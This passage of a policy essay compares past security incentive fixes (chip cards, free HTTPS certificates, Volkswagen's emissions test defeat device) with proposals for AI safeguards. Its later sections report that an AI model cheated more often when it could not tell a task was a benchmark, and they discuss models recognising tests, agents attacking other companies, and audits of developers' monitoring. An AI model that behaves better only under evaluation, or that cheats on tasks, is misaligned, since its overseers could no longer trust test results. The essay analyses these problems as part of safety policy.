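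The shift was clearer in Britain, where it was later reversed. Remote fraud there rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008, and counterfeit losses also rose because thieves could use copied magnetic stripes abroad. Total losses then fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. By then, more of Europe had switched to chip cards, and more British online shops were asking for an extra password.

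The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows who has paid for American debit fraud, in person and online. Between 2011 and 2023, total losses more than doubled, from $7.80 to $17.60 per $10,000 in transactions. The banks' share of losses fell from 60% to 28%, while the merchants' share rose from 38% to 50% and the cardholders' from under 2% to 22%. Growth in online shopping explains much of the increase for merchants. Nobody has established why cardholders pay so much more, and neither the law nor the card networks' rules on consumer protection changed between 2011 and 2021.

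The magnetic stripe is still on most American cards, and American terminals must still accept it. Hyman (2026) writes in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes* that Mastercard will let US banks omit the stripe starting in 2027, bar it from new credit and debit cards by 2029, and remove it from all of them by 2033. If Mastercard keeps to its schedule, that removal will come 41 years after France began replacing the stripe.

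### Encrypting the web

When a web page is sent without encryption, anyone who controls part of the route, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter it. HTTPS, which encrypts pages, dates from the mid-1990s, but for years many sites used it only for passwords and payments. The danger was obvious by 2010, when a free browser add-on called Firesheep let people take over the accounts of others on the same Wi-Fi network with a couple of clicks.

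A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. Companies sold certificates for an annual fee, and somebody had to install each one and remember to renew it. The sellers gained from this arrangement, and a small site saved money and trouble by going without HTTPS, while its visitors took most of the risk. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) also describes concerns about why browsers trusted particular certificate companies.

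Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, issued its first certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests and renews them automatically. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. Squarespace and Shopify contributed significantly to that growth by building the service into their platforms. Shop owners could now get encryption by default, even if they had never thought about it, much as Shopify's customers had inherited its five-character password minimum.

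Let's Encrypt (2025) reports that encrypted page loads in the Firefox browser rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years and have stayed there since. In the United States the figure is close to 95%. Let's Encrypt's director gives a starting point of 39%, probably for a slightly later date. PPC Land reports a similar rise in Google's Chrome browser, from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

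### What made websites switch

Free certificates were one of several changes. In August 2014, Google announced that its search engine would slightly favor encrypted sites. A month later, the network company Cloudflare began giving its customers free encryption. Chrome started labeling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

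The evidence for search ranking is the weakest. Google initially said the change affected fewer than 1% of searches. Site owners who depended on Google may have overestimated the effect and switched anyway, but that is hard to measure.

The warnings probably had more influence, although well over half of page loads were already encrypted when Chrome extended the warnings to every unencrypted page. Google had announced its plans in 2016, so some owners may have encrypted their sites early to avoid the warning.

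The case that free certificates spread encryption is strong if we count websites. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) says that Let's Encrypt serves more than 700 million of them. Some of those sites would have paid for a certificate, but it is hard to believe that most would have. The case is weaker if we count page loads, because a few huge sites receive much of the traffic and could always afford certificates. If ten sites received half of all page loads and a million small ones received the rest, the ten could raise the encrypted share by 50 percentage points without Let's Encrypt. Aas writes that the organization "can't claim all the credit".

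Price also can't explain why encryption is at 95% in the United States and 80% worldwide, since the certificates are free everywhere. The most likely explanation is that free certificates made encryption possible for small sites and the warnings gave their owners a reason to adopt it. No study has cleanly separated the two effects, because all sites got both within a few years.

HTTPS use then stopped rising. Google (2025) points out that the few percent of page loads still unencrypted are a very large number, and that doing nothing would let the risk persist indefinitely. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would start asking users for permission a year later before opening any unencrypted public site for the first time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*, fewer than 3% of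 page loads triggered the warning in Google's experiments. In 2015, the same warning would have interrupted people more than half the time, and many would have learned to click through it.

Criminals also got free certificates. Most phishing sites now use HTTPS, and Chrome removed its padlock symbol in 2023 because users mistook it for a sign that a site was honest. Free certificates have also left hundreds of millions of sites dependent on one nonprofit, Let's Encrypt, which in 2020 discovered a software error that affected about 3 million certificates.

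### The emissions test and Volkswagen

From the 1990s until 2017, a new car model in Europe had to pass a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A driver ran the car on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern with gentle acceleration and an average speed of 34 kilometers an hour. Every manufacturer knew the pattern and could prepare a car for it, for example by fully charging the battery and choosing tires that rolled easily.

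The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, compared official carbon dioxide test results with fuel records from ordinary drivers. Cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more by 2015.

Nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were a bigger problem. Between 2000 and 2014, Europe cut its limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometer. In 2014 the ICCT reported that, when driven on the road, the modern diesels it had examined emitted on average about seven times the newest limit. European Commission scientists had published similar warnings in 2011.

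The old test let manufacturers meet stricter limits on paper for less money. Many buyers gained too, because several countries based car taxes on the official carbon dioxide figure. People who lived beside busy roads had no part in the arrangement. A manufacturer could choose which country's authority approved a model, and it paid the laboratory, much as factories in Gujarat had paid their pollution auditors.

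Much of the gap came from legal preparation for the test, but Volkswagen went further by giving its diesel cars software that detected a laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The exhaust treatment worked fully during a test, but the software turned it down on the road.

The ICCT had asked West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment, expecting to show that cars built for strict American rules were clean. But a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

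The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 per affected car. If proper exhaust treatment would have added €300 to each car, cheating made financial sense only if the company expected a less than roughly 11% chance of getting caught. Most of the money went to the United States, where Volkswagen had sold only about 5% of the cars. European drivers and residents, who were exposed to far more of the pollution, got much less.

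### The new tests and their results

Europe had begun work on better tests before the scandal. A new laboratory cycle, WLTP, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for almost all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes, covers about twice the distance of the old cycle and reaches higher speeds. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a 90-to-120-minute road test with portable equipment, through towns, countryside and motorways.

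The scandal increased the pressure for a strict road test, but it didn't remove the manufacturers' influence. A few weeks after Volkswagen's admission, national governments agreed that cars on the road could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, a looser limit than the Commission had proposed. For diesels, that meant 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80.

Even so, diesels approved under the road test emit far less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than earlier ones that met the 80-milligram limit only in the laboratory. The results for carbon dioxide are less encouraging. The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real emissions in Germany grew from 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for those from 2022. Fuel meters in European cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about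 three and a half times their official figures. Official figures for plug-in hybrids assume that owners charge them more often than many do.

Regulators set road-test limits for nitrogen oxides, but they still limit carbon dioxide only through the laboratory test. The gap between laboratory and road emissions closed for nitrogen oxides and started growing again for carbon dioxide. Engineers also had different ways to reduce the two gases, so the road test may not explain the whole difference.

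The change had side effects. Volkswagen couldn't test all its models in time and had to park thousands of new cars at Berlin's unopened airport. The Commission planned to base future targets on the early results, and in 2018 it found signs that some manufacturers were therefore declaring higher carbon dioxide figures than they had measured. Diesels fell from about half of new car sales in 2015 to about 12% in 2024, though taxes, city driving bans and electric cars also contributed.

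### Cars and AI models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's software resembles a model that behaves better when there are signs that it is being evaluated. In the honeypot described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line that identified the task as a benchmark. In both cases, the test measured how the product behaved during testing but not how it behaved elsewhere.

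The comparison with Volkswagen fails on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to deceive regulators, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. There is no evidence that an AI developer has done anything similar. During training, a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone wanting it to. That makes the developer less guilty, but the problem is harder to fix because nobody can find and delete the lines of code responsible.

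AI models can also look worse in tests than in real use, as OpenAI found with its agents. A car company gains nothing from looking worse in tests, and an AI developer misled by such results might spend months fixing behavior that rarely occurs in practice.

Testing cars on the road was practical because the few grams of pollution an inspector measures do little damage. Waiting to see whether a customer builds a biological weapon with a model's help would be far too dangerous. For dangerous abilities, testers have to rely on imitations of real use, and a model may recognize those as tests too. Ordinary misbehavior, such as cheating on programming tasks, is easier to test for because developers can look for it in actual work, as OpenAI has started to do.

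### Which term moved

| Case | Main terms that moved | What moved them | From a known alternative to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stripe | *a*, for shops | A contract rule that charged the less secure side | About 30 years in the US (1992 to 2022) |
| Unencrypted web pages | *S* and *U*, then *V* | Free automated certificates, then browser warnings | About 25 years |
| Laboratory emissions test | *V*, then *a* | Outsiders' road measurements, then penalties and new law | About 8 years after the Commission's 2011 findings |

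The card networks changed *a*, the share of the harm that a shop bore, and let each shop decide whether a new terminal was worth buying. Nobody had to persuade shops that the magnetic stripe was weak. Let's Encrypt left the share of harm unchanged and reduced the cost of switching (*S*) and renewing (*U*) to nearly nothing. Browser warnings then identified unencrypted sites, which lost some of the recognition (*V*) they had received when they looked like any other site.

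A laboratory certificate lost much of its recognition value for car makers once anyone could read that a certified Jetta emitted 15 times the limit. The fines later raised *a*.

### Moving the losses to AI developers

The chip-card rule applied to losses that were frequent, small and easy to trace. Americans reported about 59 million fraudulent card payments in 2015, and each involved a known bank and shop, with a contract that covered both. A card network could see within months whether its rule was helping.

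An AI catastrophe provides no such feedback. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year and a new safeguard halves it. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 90% with the safeguard and 82% without it, so ten years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked. The victims would also have no contract with the developer, and the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

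The rule could still work for smaller harms. When a developer's agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim is known, and the developer's records may show where the attack came from. A law or an industry contract could make the developer pay the full damages if an agreed safeguard, such as monitoring, was off at the time. The victim would not have to prove that the missing safeguard caused the attack, just as a bank doesn't have to prove that a shop was careless.

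Such a rule needs an agreed safeguard. Chip cards had a long record in other countries before American card networks relied on them, and the networks gave shops more than three years' notice. An AI rule with that much notice could be out of date before it took effect, since OpenAI stopped using one of its main coding tests 18 months after introducing it. A standards body would have to revise its list of safeguards every few months, or specify results instead of methods.

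### Making safeguards cheap and visible

Lowering the cost of better controls is probably the easiest approach in AI, because it works even when a developer bears little of the harm. The firm in the earlier example rejected a control worth $2 million to it because the change would have cost $5 million. If a shared project cut the cost to $1 million, the firm would adopt the control without any change in the law.

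A nonprofit could maintain monitoring software, test environments and classifier training data for any developer to use. Five sponsors, including the browser maker Mozilla and the network companies Cisco and Akamai, committed money to start Let's Encrypt before anyone knew whether it would work. AI developers could fund a similar project without agreeing to slow down.

But AI safeguards are harder to share than encryption, which is the same for every website. Anthropic's low-compute probe reads numbers from inside a particular model, so another developer would have to train its own probe and repeat the work for each new model. If every developer used the same classifier, one way of disguising a harmful request could get past it everywhere. Even with free safeguards, developers would still lose customers by refusing requests.

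Outsiders can check a website's encryption more easily than an AI developer's controls. A browser can check whether a page is encrypted every time someone opens it, and the site can't prevent the check. Someone who uses an AI model can't see whether anyone monitors the developer's internal agents. Browser makers could also warn people, and they had a reason to, because their own users were at risk. The closest equivalent in AI may be a large customer such as a government, which could refuse to buy from developers that keep basic facts about their controls secret.

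The road test suggests how outsiders might check those facts. Since 2020, European authorities have had to test cars already on the market instead of relying on examples supplied by the manufacturer. An AI evaluator could likewise test, without notice, the version of a model that customers are using, and examine a sample of real work with personal details removed.

The speed of AI development limits this. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will last four months, and OpenAI may have replaced the models being tested by the time it ends. Monitoring systems and emergency procedures last longer than any one model, so the results of testing those could stay useful for longer. For example, an evaluator could secretly stage a suspicious action by an agent, check whether an alert arrives within OpenAI's 30-minute target, and repeat the exercise after every major release.
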